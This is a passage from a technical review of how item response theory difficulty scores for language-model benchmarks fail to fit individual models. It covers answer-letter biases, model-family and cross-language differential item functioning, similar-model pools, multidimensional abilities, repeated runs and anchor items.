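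Xiao and Cheng compared each model's answers to the original questions and to paraphrases, so that each model served as its own control. They tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Training on the test questions widened the gap between original and paraphrase by an average of 18.7 percentage points relative to the base model, while training on the legitimate practice questions had no detectable effect. The method misses models that memorized the paraphrases. Switching to paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models, but a ranking is based on averages over thousands of questions, so it can stay the same even when the difficulty scores of individual questions are wrong.

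### Person fit in the medical benchmark

DIF tests need several testers in each group, so they can't assess a single target model. Person-fit statistics can, since they measure how surprising one tester's whole pattern of answers is. The usual one, l_z (Luo and colleagues write it Zh), standardizes l, the log-likelihood of the tester's answers:

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Suppose four items have difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One model solves only the two easiest and another solves only the two hardest. Both have two correct answers, so the 1PL gives both an ability of 0. The first model's l_z is +0.9 and the second's is −4.5. A strongly negative value means the model failed items it was expected to solve, solved items it was expected to fail, or both.

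Luo and colleagues calculated l_z for each of their 71 models in each of the 11 topics and flagged values below −1.96. If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, about 20 of the 781 combinations would fall below that cut-off by chance. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites a 2001 proof that l_z doesn't follow that distribution when ability is estimated, as it is here, so the cut-off is only approximate.

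Flagged combinations occurred at every level of ability but were most common among weak models. Many of these models had solved at least three questions that fewer than 20% of the models could solve. Luo and colleagues attribute this to "format brittleness", meaning that a question's surface form affects the model more than the question's difficulty does. Guessing is a simpler explanation for at least some of these results. The questions are multiple-choice, but a 2PL curve has no guessing floor, so it puts a weak model's chance of answering a hard question correctly near zero.

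Luo and colleagues also sorted the questions into five tiers of difficulty. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1's accuracy fell, as expected, from 73.1% on the easiest tier to 2.6% on the hardest. But the accuracy of Codex Mini, one of the best models, rose from 88.5% on the easiest tier to 98.1% on the next. They call any model with such a reversal "difficulty-insensitive". That label is too strong, because it also covers GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy rose by an amount that rounds to 0.0 points.

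Most of the strong models on the list show the same reversal, scoring lower on the easiest tier than on the next easiest. This suggests that the cause lies in the questions. In the 2PL, a model of ability 2 has an 89% chance of answering a question with a difficulty of −5 and a discrimination of 0.3 correctly, but a more than 99% chance on one with a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 2. If the questions in the two tiers differ in this way, the reversal can occur even when the 2PL fits the data.

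### Predicting answers that the fit has not used

Researchers can test whether difficulty scores apply to a new model by hiding some of its answers and using the scores to predict them. Luo and colleagues estimated the items' parameters from 57 models. For each remaining model, they estimated its ability from 80% of the items and predicted its answers to the other 20% with 83.3% accuracy.

That accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. Even knowing a model's exact chance of success on each question wouldn't let you predict every answer. If the chance is 73%, the best prediction is wrong 27% of the time. And if a model solves 83% of the questions, always predicting success would be just as accurate. Luo and colleagues had also removed 455 of their 1,100 questions, mostly because the answers didn't follow the main pattern in their topic closely enough. With all the questions included,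 accuracy was 81.2%. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the questions that were hardest to predict, and a user who needs one of the removed questions has no score for it.

How strict a test is also depends on what it holds out. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) separates predictions about new items in tasks the target has partly answered from predictions about entirely new tasks. Predicting results on new tasks is a stricter test of whether one ability covers different skills. Similarly, holding out a whole family of models is stricter than holding out models at random, because a random choice usually leaves close relatives of the held-out models in the pool.

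Repeated runs can separate misfit from luck. For example, an evaluator could run the target ten times on each item where the 1PL gives it a 73% chance of success. If the difficulty scores are right for this model, about 97% of the items will have between five and ten successes. If ε is +2 on half of the items and −2 on the rest, they will form two clusters, one near nine or ten successes and the other near three.

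## Measured misfit across model families, answer formats and languages

Three studies from 2026 looked for misfit in real response matrices. They compared individual models, families of models, and translations of the same questions.

### A map of models and items

The most detailed comparison comes from *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. The researchers took the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, the collection of mixed reasoning tasks, and added a distance term to the 1PL:

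logit p = θ − b − distance

The last term is the straight-line distance between the model and the item on the study's two-dimensional map. Suppose θ − b is 2 for two equally able models, one 1 unit from the item and the other 3 units away. The closer model's log-odds are 1, which gives it a 73% chance of success, while the farther model's are −1, which gives it a 27% chance. Distance can't be negative, so the term never raises the chance of success, and the abilities and difficulties adjust to make up for the average distance. Misfit corresponds to a model being unusually close to or far from an item.

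Representing misfit with two coordinates for each model and each item takes about 14,000 numbers, compared with about 7.8 million for a separate value for every pair of model and item. However, the coordinates require an item close to one model to be fairly close to that model's neighbours too.

The fit used only whether each answer was right or wrong, but items from the same task often landed in different places depending on their correct answer. Navigation, for example, asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. Its 145 items with the answer "No" and 105 items with the answer "Yes" formed separate clusters. To measure this grouping, the researchers counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task had the same correct answer. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all the neighbours match.

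| Type of correct answer | Items | Grouping on the map | Grouping after adding answer effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 937 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| True or False | 250 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Valid or Invalid | 250 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| A letter | 4,074 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| A number | 250 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The last column comes from a second fit, which also gives each model a bonus or penalty that depends on which answer is correct, such as "Yes" or "B". These answer effects account for much of the grouping, which disappears from the map.

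Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, has the most extreme cases. A model called BgGPT solved all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma solved all the "No" items and none of the "Yes" items. A model that always gave the same answer would produce such a pattern, but the records show only whether each answer was right, not what it was. Both models have an accuracy near 50%, which doesn't show that they fail on different halves of the task.

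Such biases also distort difficulty scores. Suppose 60% of the models in a pool answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, while 30% always answer "Yes" and 10% always answer "No". A question whose answer is "Yes" then has a success rate of 78%, and an equally hard question whose answer is "No" has a success rate of 58%. If we treat the models as equally able, the 1PL puts the two questions 0.94 logits apart. A target model without the pool's bias would be equally likely to answer either one correctly.

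### Two models 14 correct answers apart

The researchers also compared a variant of the small model Phi-3-mini with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Phi solved 3,253 of the 5,761 items and DeepSeek solved 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right.

Equally able models also disagree by chance, so the 37% disagreement between these two is less striking than it looks. If each had an independent 56% chance of solving every item, they would disagree on about 49% of them. The expected figure is lower when items differ in difficulty, because both models tend to solve the easy items and miss the hard ones. But even with no misfit, the 1PL would predict disagreement on about 30% of items if the difficulties had a standard deviation of 2 logits.

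The differences between tasks are better evidence.

| Task | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective order | 92.0% | 56.0% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.6% | 55.6% |
| Object counting | 39.2% | 61.2% |

Each task has 250 items, so the standard error of these differences is about four percentage points, and gaps of 22 to 36 points in opposite directions are too large to be due to chance.

Part of the contrast involves the correct answers. Averaged over all items, the answer effects raised Phi's log-odds by 0.84 and lowered DeepSeek's by 1.30. Leaving them out of the models' scores moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The median change among the 1,348 models was only 61 places, or 22 when the answer effects could differ by task.

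The answer effects describe where models succeed, but subtracting them doesn't necessarily recover ability, so the adjusted ranking can't be assumed to be the true one. A separate test on 17 models compared rankings based on answer letters with a ranking based on the text of the options. Adjusting the letter-based ranking for letter effects reduced its rank correlation with the text-based one from 0.98 to 0.88.

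The map also captures more than answer effects. For 100 of the models, the researchers hid about a tenth of the results and tried to predict them, repeating this ten times. Their baseline already included an effect for each model on every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map lowered the log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) from 0.3538 to 0.3320. The typical probability given to the actual result therefore rose from 70.2% to 71.7%, a factor of 1.02. When Paquin and Jain gave models separate STEM and non-STEM abilities on MMLU, the factor was only 1.0003.

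The improvement appeared in all ten rounds, but the rounds overlapped, so they are not ten independent confirmations. The baseline was more complex than an ordinary 1PL, so the figures don't show how much accuracy the 1PL loses by ignoring misfit altogether. The fit can place a model on the map only after that model has answered some of the items.

### Scoring the letter or the text

The researchers ran 18 open models on 2,399 questions from BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR to see whether misfit differs between scoring the option letters, such as "(B)", and scoring the full text of the options, such as "bottlenose dolphin". They used the same prompt, with lettered options, for both.

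Scoring the answer letters instead of the answer text made items group more strongly by correct answer, with an increase of 0.063 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095) across 17 of the models. Including the 18th, which has 360 million parameters, raised the increase to 0.091, so one weak model can noticeably change the pattern. Printing the letters but still scoring the text weakened the grouping by a smaller amount.

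A preference for certain letters explains few of the models' choices. When the researchers reassigned the letters but left the options in place, models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same letter in 19%. Because the options didn't move, a model that kept its option may have chosen it for either its content or its position.

Text scoring has its own bias towards short options, because the researchers added up the log-probabilities of all the words in an option without correcting for length. Difficulty scores based on either method therefore partly reflect how the answers were scored, and these effects may not apply to a target model that writes out its answer.

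### Differences between model families

Related models may also share misfits, but the Qwen-only pool in *RIDE* was too small to test this properly. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for differential item functioning (DIF) across the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, using up to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks.

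Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the models into two halves by owner, the account that uploaded them, so that no owner's models are in both halves.
2. In one half, estimate each model's abilities without using family labels. Then estimate how much easier or harder each item is for each family than those abilities imply.
3. Sort the items into groups by subject and easiness. In each group, keep the half with the smallest gap between the most and least favoured families.
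4. Score the models in the other half on the items that remain, then swap the halves and repeat.

If a group had 40 items and 20 remain, each remaining item counts double, which preserves the benchmark's mix of subjects and its rough spread of easiness. Splitting the models by owner keeps one person's nearly identical models in the same half, which a random split would not do. Different owners still modify the same base models, so the two halves share model families by design.

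A shorter test changes rankings even if its items have no special property. Zheng and Yang therefore also drew 1,000 random subtests for each benchmark, with the same number of items from every group. The table shows how often each type of subtest reversed the order of two models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Rank agreement with full test | Reversals, low-DIF items | Reversals, random items | Difference in points |
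|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BBH | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed. But on MMLU-Pro, removing the items with the largest family differences made the order of two nearly tied models close to random. The effect extended beyond near ties. Among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 23.6% reversed, compared with 4.5% on random subtests.

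Differences between families explain only part of this. Nearly tied models from the same family also reversed order more often than on random subtests, by about ten points on each of the four benchmarks that showed an effect, so removing high-DIF items evidently changes the test in other ways too. For pairs from different families, the increase was larger by 6.7 points on BBH, 9.3 on HellaSwag, 13.9 on MMLU and 18.0 on MMLU-Pro.

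No model family scored higher on the low-DIF version of every benchmark. Gemma models, for example, scored 2.0 points higher on the low-DIF version of MMLU than on the full test, but 0.5 points lower on the low-DIF version of HellaSwag. A single correction for Gemma models would therefore not fix the difficulty scores.

The item-level results matter more than the rankings to someone using difficulty scores. Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in the two halves, and the two sets of estimates had correlations of 0.31 to 0.59. About 32% to 39% of the items with the largest effects in one half were also among the largest in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. WinoGrande's estimates also agreed, with a correlation of 0.47, so its items do favour particular families, but those effects didn't produce extra reversals.

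These items are hard to recognize by reading them. Zheng and Yang had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 label 250 items that showed large, repeated family effects and 250 similar items that did not. The labels covered ten features, such as wordplay, factual knowledge and quantitative reasoning. No feature was reliably more common in either set. The labels were broad and no human expert checked them, so a narrower cause, such as one kind of chemistry question, could have gone unnoticed.

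### Bias or several real skills

A family effect could also reflect a real difference in skill. If a model family is better at history than at other subjects, history questions will look unexpectedly easy for it, even though nothing is wrong with the questions.

Models differ in which skills they are strongest in. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of natural science. For each of 15 models and each demand, they estimated the level at which the model succeeds half the time, using only questions on which no other demand was rated higher. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length were stronger in logic, mathematics and picking out relevant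 information, even when they were fairly small. Zheng and Yang cite the version published in *Nature* in April 2026 to support the view that results can look like DIF when questions draw on several skills.

They tried to rule this out by estimating many abilities for each model instead of one. For each benchmark, they chose the number of abilities, between 8 and 128, that best predicted hidden answers. Family effects remained and recurred among models from different owners. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the skills explanation, in which one or two broad abilities account for everything.

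The analysis doesn't rule out finer differences in skill. In five of the ten fits, the largest number of abilities tried gave the best predictions, but the analysis used a smaller number because it did almost as well. The size of the excess in reversals also depends on how the abilities were estimated. A more direct fit reduced it from 16.9 to 7.5 points on BBH and from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU, but only from 28.6 to 23.1 on MMLU-Pro.

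As a stricter test, Zheng and Yang then tried to replace low-DIF items with others that made nearly the same demands on the models' estimated abilities. If skills explained the reversals, the replacement should make no difference. But when they required items to match within half a logit, the items they could replace carried only 0.2% of the scoring weight on MMLU-Pro and 0.1% on BBH, and MMLU had a single matching pair. The test is therefore almost uninformative for those three benchmarks. With a looser limit of one logit, they could match about 31% of HellaSwag's weight, and an excess of 6.9 points remained.

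The two explanations are also hard to separate mathematically. With five families, any set of family effects is equivalent to at most four extra abilities, each with the same value for all members of a family. A statistical model with enough abilities can therefore represent any family difference as a difference in skill. Deciding which explanation is right requires evidence from outside the response matrix, such as the AI models' training data.

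The dispute matters for judging whether a benchmark is fair, because an advantage in chemistry should count on a chemistry test but an advantage from having memorized the questions should not. It matters much less for applying a difficulty score, because a single score per item will be wrong for some model families in either case. The "Yes" and "No" patterns in BBH are easier to judge, since nobody would count a tendency to answer "Yes" as a reasoning skill.

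### The same questions in other languages

Translating a benchmark changes its questions but not the pool of models answering them. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested 102 models on 250 school maths problems from MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. They fitted a separate 1PL model for each language and, for Global MMLU, for each of six subject areas.

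The average rank correlation between question difficulties in two languages was 0.498 on MGSM and 0.524 on Global MMLU. At that level, two randomly chosen questions keep the same order of difficulty in the other language about two-thirds of the time. On MGSM, the correlation was as high as 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

Estimation error must account for some of the disagreement between languages. Dhar and colleagues checked how well random halves of the pool agreed on discrimination and guessing, but not on difficulty. They also fitted the 1PL to the same answers in two ways, and the resulting difficulties correlated at 0.93 on average. Even if error limited the correlation between languages to 0.8, correcting for it would raise the observed 0.50 only to about 0.62, so much of the disagreement is probably real.

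To find the questions responsible, they compared each language with English. A language can be harder for models overall, so they first aligned the two scales using the quarter of questions whose rank varied least between languages. They then tested the remaining questions for DIF. On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of these shifted significantly in difficulty, or about 36% of all 250 problems. The next table gives the results for Global MMLU.

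| Language | Tested questions with a significant shift | Average size of shift, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

The average shifts include all tested questions and ignore direction, so random error makes them larger. The significance tests may also find significant differences too often, because many of the models are probably related. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between Swahili and the other languages.

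Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions keep their difficulty better in translation than questions in other subjects. Their rank correlations support this, at 0.59 for science and medicine and 0.49 for other subjects. But in their DIF tests, the share of shifted questions was highest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (45.1%) and lowest in the humanities (23.5%). Both could be true if the science questions vary more in difficulty. Their order would then stay the same despite larger shifts, which would be easier to detect.

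*The Masked Advantage* (2026) instead assumes that each question is equally difficult in every language, and gives each model a separate ability for each language. When it compares a model's log-odds of answering the same question correctly in two languages, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability remains.

If every question became one logit harder in Swahili, the two approaches would fit equally well, because adding 1 to every difficulty has the same effect as subtracting 1 from every ability. They differ when some questions shift more than others, since a separate ability for Swahili can capture a model's average drop but not how that drop varies between questions. Assuming equal difficulty may therefore be adequate for comparing a model's overall performance in two languages, but it is a poor basis for applying English difficulty scores to individual Swahili questions.

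The skills problem also arises here. A shift may come from a bad translation, which is a fault in the question, or from a long word problem that requires more Swahili than a short one, in which case the model lacks a skill. The tests can't distinguish between these causes.

### Limits for current frontier models

The BBH map, the family comparison and the language study cover only open models, and those in the language study have fewer than 20 billion parameters. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues included closed models, such as GPT-4o and o1, but newer models now outperform them. None of these results shows how large the misfits of today's leading models are.

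The benchmarks are also too easy to reveal such misfits. A model whose ability is 4 logits above an item's difficulty has a 98% chance of success, and a misfit of −1 logit lowers this only to 95%. When ability and difficulty are equal, the same misfit lowers the chance from 50% to 27%. A leading model could therefore appear to fit well on MMLU and still have large misfits on a benchmark that is hard for it.

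The answer biases are the least likely to carry over unchanged. The scoring experiment compared the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, without any reasoning beforehand. A model that works through a Navigation problem before answering may not tend to say "Yes", or it may have other biases that nobody has measured this way.

More data of the same kind would be hard to get for leading models. Zheng and Yang's main analysis needed at least 20 models per family, from many different owners. A company with closed models releases only a few at a time, and outsiders can't upload modified versions of them. Even if all of one company's models shared a misfit, this method would have too few models to estimate it for each item.

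## Fitting difficulty scores to a particular model

An evaluator who can't collect hundreds of models from the target's family can still run the target, and even a few of its answers help correct a pool's difficulty scores. Methods differ in how many answers they need and which kinds of misfit they can correct.

### Choosing a pool that resembles the target

The most direct remedy is to calibrate on models like the target. In the earlier example of two families, a pool mostly from family A underestimated an item's difficulty for family B by 2.11 logits. Forty independent models from family B would give the right difficulty on average, with a standard error of about 0.35 logits. A score from 1,000 mixed models would be more precise but far worse, because it would still be off by 2.11 logits. But if the families differed by only 0.2 logits on the item, the larger mixed pool would usually come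 closer.

Evaluators often don't know which models resemble the target. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, use the target's own answers to identify them. The target first answers ten items that represent the benchmark, and a program keeps the pool models whose results on those items are closest to the target's. The program then uses those models' results to choose 10 to 30 more items for the target and to predict the target's accuracy on the whole benchmark.

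Across five benchmarks and more than 300 models, this method reduced the average error in estimated accuracy by 31.4% compared with the best competing methods. On ARC, with 20 items per target, the error fell from 4.6 to 3.1 percentage points. On GSM8K, about 40 similar models per target worked best. Smaller pools gave noisy estimates, and larger ones included models that behaved differently from the target. The models selected for a target tended to come from its own family.

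These figures describe a model's overall accuracy, so they don't show that the 40 models give the right difficulty for each item. Ten right-or-wrong answers are also a crude test of similarity, since two unrelated models can easily agree on one or two extra items by chance.

The method also needs similar models to choose from. Yuan and colleagues divided their models into pool and targets at random, so many targets probably had relatives in the pool. A new model stronger than every model in the pool has no similar model there. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of predicting a benchmark score from a few answers, on 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on similarity between models and got much worse when the targets were stronger than the pool. A new method of their own still beat the plain average of a random sample of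 the target's answers, but usually by only a little.

*Zipbench* (2026) reports a better result. Its method used the weakest 75% of a set of models to predict the accuracy of the stronger ones, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 to 27.6 points for five competing methods. However, next year's models may differ from the weakest 75% much more than the top quarter does.

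### Giving each model several abilities

Multidimensional IRT keeps the whole pool but replaces the single ability with several. With two abilities, the 2PL becomes:

logit p = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d

Here a₁ and a₂ show how much the item depends on each ability, and a higher d makes the item easier. The earlier model X has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in law, and Y has the reverse. For a pure mathematics question with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and d = −1, X's log-odds are 1 and Y's are −1. Their chances are 73% and 27%, whereas a single overall ability gave both 50%. The order of items by difficulty now depends on the target's mix of abilities, so no single number per item can express it.

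To apply this to a new target, an evaluator estimates the item parameters from the pool, holds them fixed, and estimates the target's abilities from its answers to some of the items. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) estimates ten abilities from 100 items. Estimating that many abilities from so few answers reduces precision. If the target has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, estimating one ability from all 100 answers gives a standard error of 0.2 logits, while estimating ten separate abilities from ten answers each gives a standard error of 0.63 logits for each ability.

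It is also unclear how many abilities a model needs. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* cites earlier work in which a few abilities were often enough to explain performance. But Zheng and Yang needed 8 to 128 to predict individual answers well, and differences between families remained. Both findings could be right, because a few broad abilities may explain most of the variation in total scores but not the finer pattern of answers.

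Estimating abilities in several subject areas together can reduce the data needed for each. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) does this by using the correlations between them. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, this gave more accurate results than the competing methods, but it left some variation unexplained, especially in quantitative subjects. Flawed items also remained a problem.

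Extra abilities can only represent patterns that appear in the pool's results. If only the target has memorized a question, the pool's results won't show it, and only the target's own results on that question can reveal the misfit.

### Running the target many times

An evaluator can measure the target model's success rate on an item directly by running the model on that item repeatedly. This requires no pool and no assumption about which models are alike. The measured rate also reflects every cause of misfit, from memorization to an unusual prompt, because the evaluator runs the target under the conditions of interest.

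But unlike a difficulty score, a model's success rate on an item depends on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. Results from one model can't separate the two. A rate of 25% is enough for deciding whether to train this model more on a question, but it doesn't show whether other models would also struggle with it.

A solve rate estimated from a few runs is also imprecise. If the target model solves an item in 2 of 8 runs, a standard 95% interval for its true solve rate extends from about 7% to 59%. The runs must vary independently, but they mostly repeat one answer if the evaluator sets the model to always choose its most probable next token.

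Questions that the target model always solves are all tied at 100%, and those it never solves are tied at 0%. A model that fails a question in all eight runs could still have a true success rate as high as 31% (the upper 95% limit). After 100 failures the limit is 3%. *Item Response Scaling Laws* took up to 2,500 samples per question from 12 models on 120 questions. After 2,500 failures the limit is about 0.1%, but two questions that the model never solved would still be tied, and few evaluators can afford so many runs on a large benchmark.

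### Combining the pool's score with the target's runs

In a Bayesian estimate, the pool's difficulty score provides the prior for the target model's log-odds of success on the item, and the target's own runs provide the likelihood. The prior's width is the typical size of the gap between the target's log-odds and the value predicted from the pool's score.

Suppose the pool's score and the target's ability give a log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance. Suppose also that misfits for this target follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and that the target solves the item in 2 of 8 runs. Writing x for the target's true log-odds on this item and p for the matching chance of success, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant:

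−(x − 1)² / 2 + 2x − 8 log(1 + e^x)

The first term penalizes distance from the pool's prediction. The other two are the usual log-likelihood, with a count of successes in place of a single answer, as in the method of Takayama and Shimizu. The expression is highest where its slope is zero:

8p − 2 = 1 − x

The left side is the expected number of successes minus the observed two, and the right side is how far x has moved below the pool's prediction. They are equal when x is about −0.34, which corresponds to a 42% chance of success. The expected number of successes is then 3.34, 1.34 more than observed, so the estimated misfit is −1.34 logits. The 42% lies between the raw 25% and the pool's 73%, and its uncertainty is still large, with a 95% interval from roughly 19% to 69%.

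The next table shows how the estimate changes with the number of runs and the size of the misfit. In every case, the pool's prediction is 73% and the target succeeds in 25% of its runs.

| Standard deviation of misfit | 1 of 4 runs | 2 of 8 runs | 10 of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 logits | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| 1 logit | 50% | 42% | 30% |
| 2 logits | 35% | 31% | 26% |

The prior's standard deviation matters a lot when there are few runs, and an evaluator has to estimate it. One way is to run the target several times on a sample of items, estimate its ability, and choose the standard deviation that makes the observed counts most probable. Sampling error in the pool's difficulty estimates should also widen the prior. If an estimate comes from only 12 testers and has a standard error of 0.58 logits, the prior's standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.16.

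The combined estimate can also rank items that the target never solves. If the target fails all eight runs on each of two items, and the pool's predictions are log-odds of 1 and −1, the combined estimates are 26% and 12%. That order comes entirely from the pool, so it is only as reliable as the pool's scores are for this target.

The misfits may also not follow a normal distribution. If the target model has memorized 5% of the questions and fits the pool's scores on the rest, most misfits are near zero and a few are very large. A single normal prior will then pull the estimates for the memorized questions too far towards the pool's prediction and leave too much noise in the others. A mixture of two distributions would fit better, but estimating it takes more data.

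*Learning More from Less* (2026) combines the two sources more simply. It calculates the share of pool models that solved each item, fits a regression from that share to the target's answers on a small set of items, and uses the fitted line to predict the target's results on the rest of the benchmark. This adjusts for a target that is stronger or weaker than the pool, but it can't correct the misfit on a particular item, because items with the same share get the same prediction.

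### Whether one model's confidence reveals pool difficulty

Building a pool takes a lot of resources, so researchers have also asked whether one model's behaviour can reveal how hard an item is for other models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, using 500 maths problems from the HARP benchmark and 500 from the AMC part of *Easy2Hard-Bench*. Their pool had eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they compared signs of its uncertainty on each problem with the failure rate of the other seven.

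One signal was inconsistency, the share of answer pairs that disagreed when the model answered seven rewordings of a problem, including a dialogue and a Chinese translation. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered E to a problem about complex numbers that 75% of the pool missed. Over the seven rewordings, it answered E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer twice. Only 4 of the 21 possible pairs matched, so its inconsistency was 0.81.

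Another signal, semantic entropy, measures how widely seven answers to the original wording are spread across different solutions. The researchers also recorded the solution's length and the average uncertainty about the next token. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with the other models' failure rate.

| Signal | AMC, all problems | HARP, all problems | AMC, solved problems only | HARP, solved problems only |
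|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.398 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.481 |
| Next-token uncertainty | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

The right-hand columns include only problems that the model itself got right, so the correlations there show that a model's hesitation contains some information about difficulty beyond whether it succeeded. Among problems it got wrong, the correlations were much weaker, between 0.14 and 0.21. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first two signals come from four models per dataset and the others from all eight.

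Solution length is the most practical of these signals because it requires only one run. To measure inconsistency, someone must write and check seven rewordings of the question, and the model must then answer each one. Inconsistency did have some value outside mathematics, where its correlation with the pool's failure rate was between 0.24 and 0.48 on reading comprehension, logical deduction and MMLU questions.

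A correlation near 0.5 is too weak to replace a calibration, but the failure rates of small pools don't match each other closely either. Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways. The median correlation between the two groups' failure rates was 0.818 on the AMC problems and 0.463 on HARP. The pool's failure rates correlated with the human difficulty labels at 0.535 on AMC and 0.354 on HARP. On HARP, one model's inconsistency therefore correlated with the failure rate of the other seven about as well as the failure rates of two groups of four correlated with each other.

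### Keeping the scale stable with anchor items

Any correction for a particular model soon needs updating, because developers release new models and benchmarks gain new questions. Recalibrating everything each time would move the scale's zero point, so old and new scores would no longer be comparable. Educational testers avoid this by holding the difficulties of some questions, called anchor items, fixed while they estimate everything else.

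Suppose a group of equally able new models solves anchor items of difficulty 0 in 73% of attempts. Their ability on the old scale is then 1. If they solve a new item half the time, its difficulty is also 1, and the older models don't have to attempt it.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) applied this method to language models using a multidimensional 2PL. They first calibrated one dataset, then grouped its items by their estimated parameters and picked a representative item from each group as an anchor. They added more datasets one at a time, keeping the parameters of all earlier anchors fixed. At each step, they used test models' answers to the anchors to predict the models' accuracy on the full new dataset.

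The researchers tested this on 395 models with the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by two to three percentage points on average. The error stayed low as the chain of datasets grew. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the predicted and actual rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.94, the same as when they re-estimated everything at each step. With a random sample of 100 questions, the correlation was 0.91.

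The advantage over random sampling was larger with 25 anchors (0.88 against 0.82) and had almost disappeared with 200. On MMLU, it disappeared by 50 anchors. Some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions, so 100 anchors are the entire test and the correlation of 0.98 at that size is unsurprising. Choosing the items with the highest discrimination as anchors made the predictions much worse, because those items covered only a narrow part of the scale. The method also needed a fairly large pool of models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 models and became reliable at about 100.

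Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order to imitate the passage of time. Their results therefore show that the linking works for models from the same leaderboards, but not whether anchors keep their difficulty for later generations of models.

### When anchors change for new models

Anchors work only if they are as hard for new models as they were for old ones of the same ability. Suppose the new models in the example have trained on many questions like the anchors, which makes every anchor one logit easier for them. They now solve 88% of the anchors, so the fit overestimates their ability as 2 instead of 1. Because they still solve the new item half the time, the fit also overestimates its difficulty as 2 instead of 1.

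Researchers can't detect this error from the responses if all the anchors shift equally, because a general gain in ability would produce the same results. If only one anchor in ten shifts, they can spot it by comparing it with the other nine and drop it. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) faces the same problem when comparing languages. It relies on anchor prompts that it assumes are equally hard in every language, because otherwise its statistical model couldn't separate a language's overall difficulty from the extra difficulty of individual prompts in that language.

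Such shifts can happen without cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a growing set of legitimate practices for using knowledge of evaluation tasks during training. Old, well-known anchors are more exposed to these practices than new items. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) add that routine updates and incidental exposure to test data can change a model's results.

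For human exams, Rupp and Zumbo (2003), in *Which Model is Best?*, found that changes in item difficulty cause only minor bias in most practical circumstances. But the changes may be larger for language models. In Paquin and Jain's MMLU comparison, item difficulty differed between early and newer models by far more than sampling noise would explain.

Anchors can also become too easy. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only items that at least one model in its pool solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If the target model's ability is outside the pool's range, few of these items will be informative, so the method generates new items near the target model's limit and adds them to the same scale.

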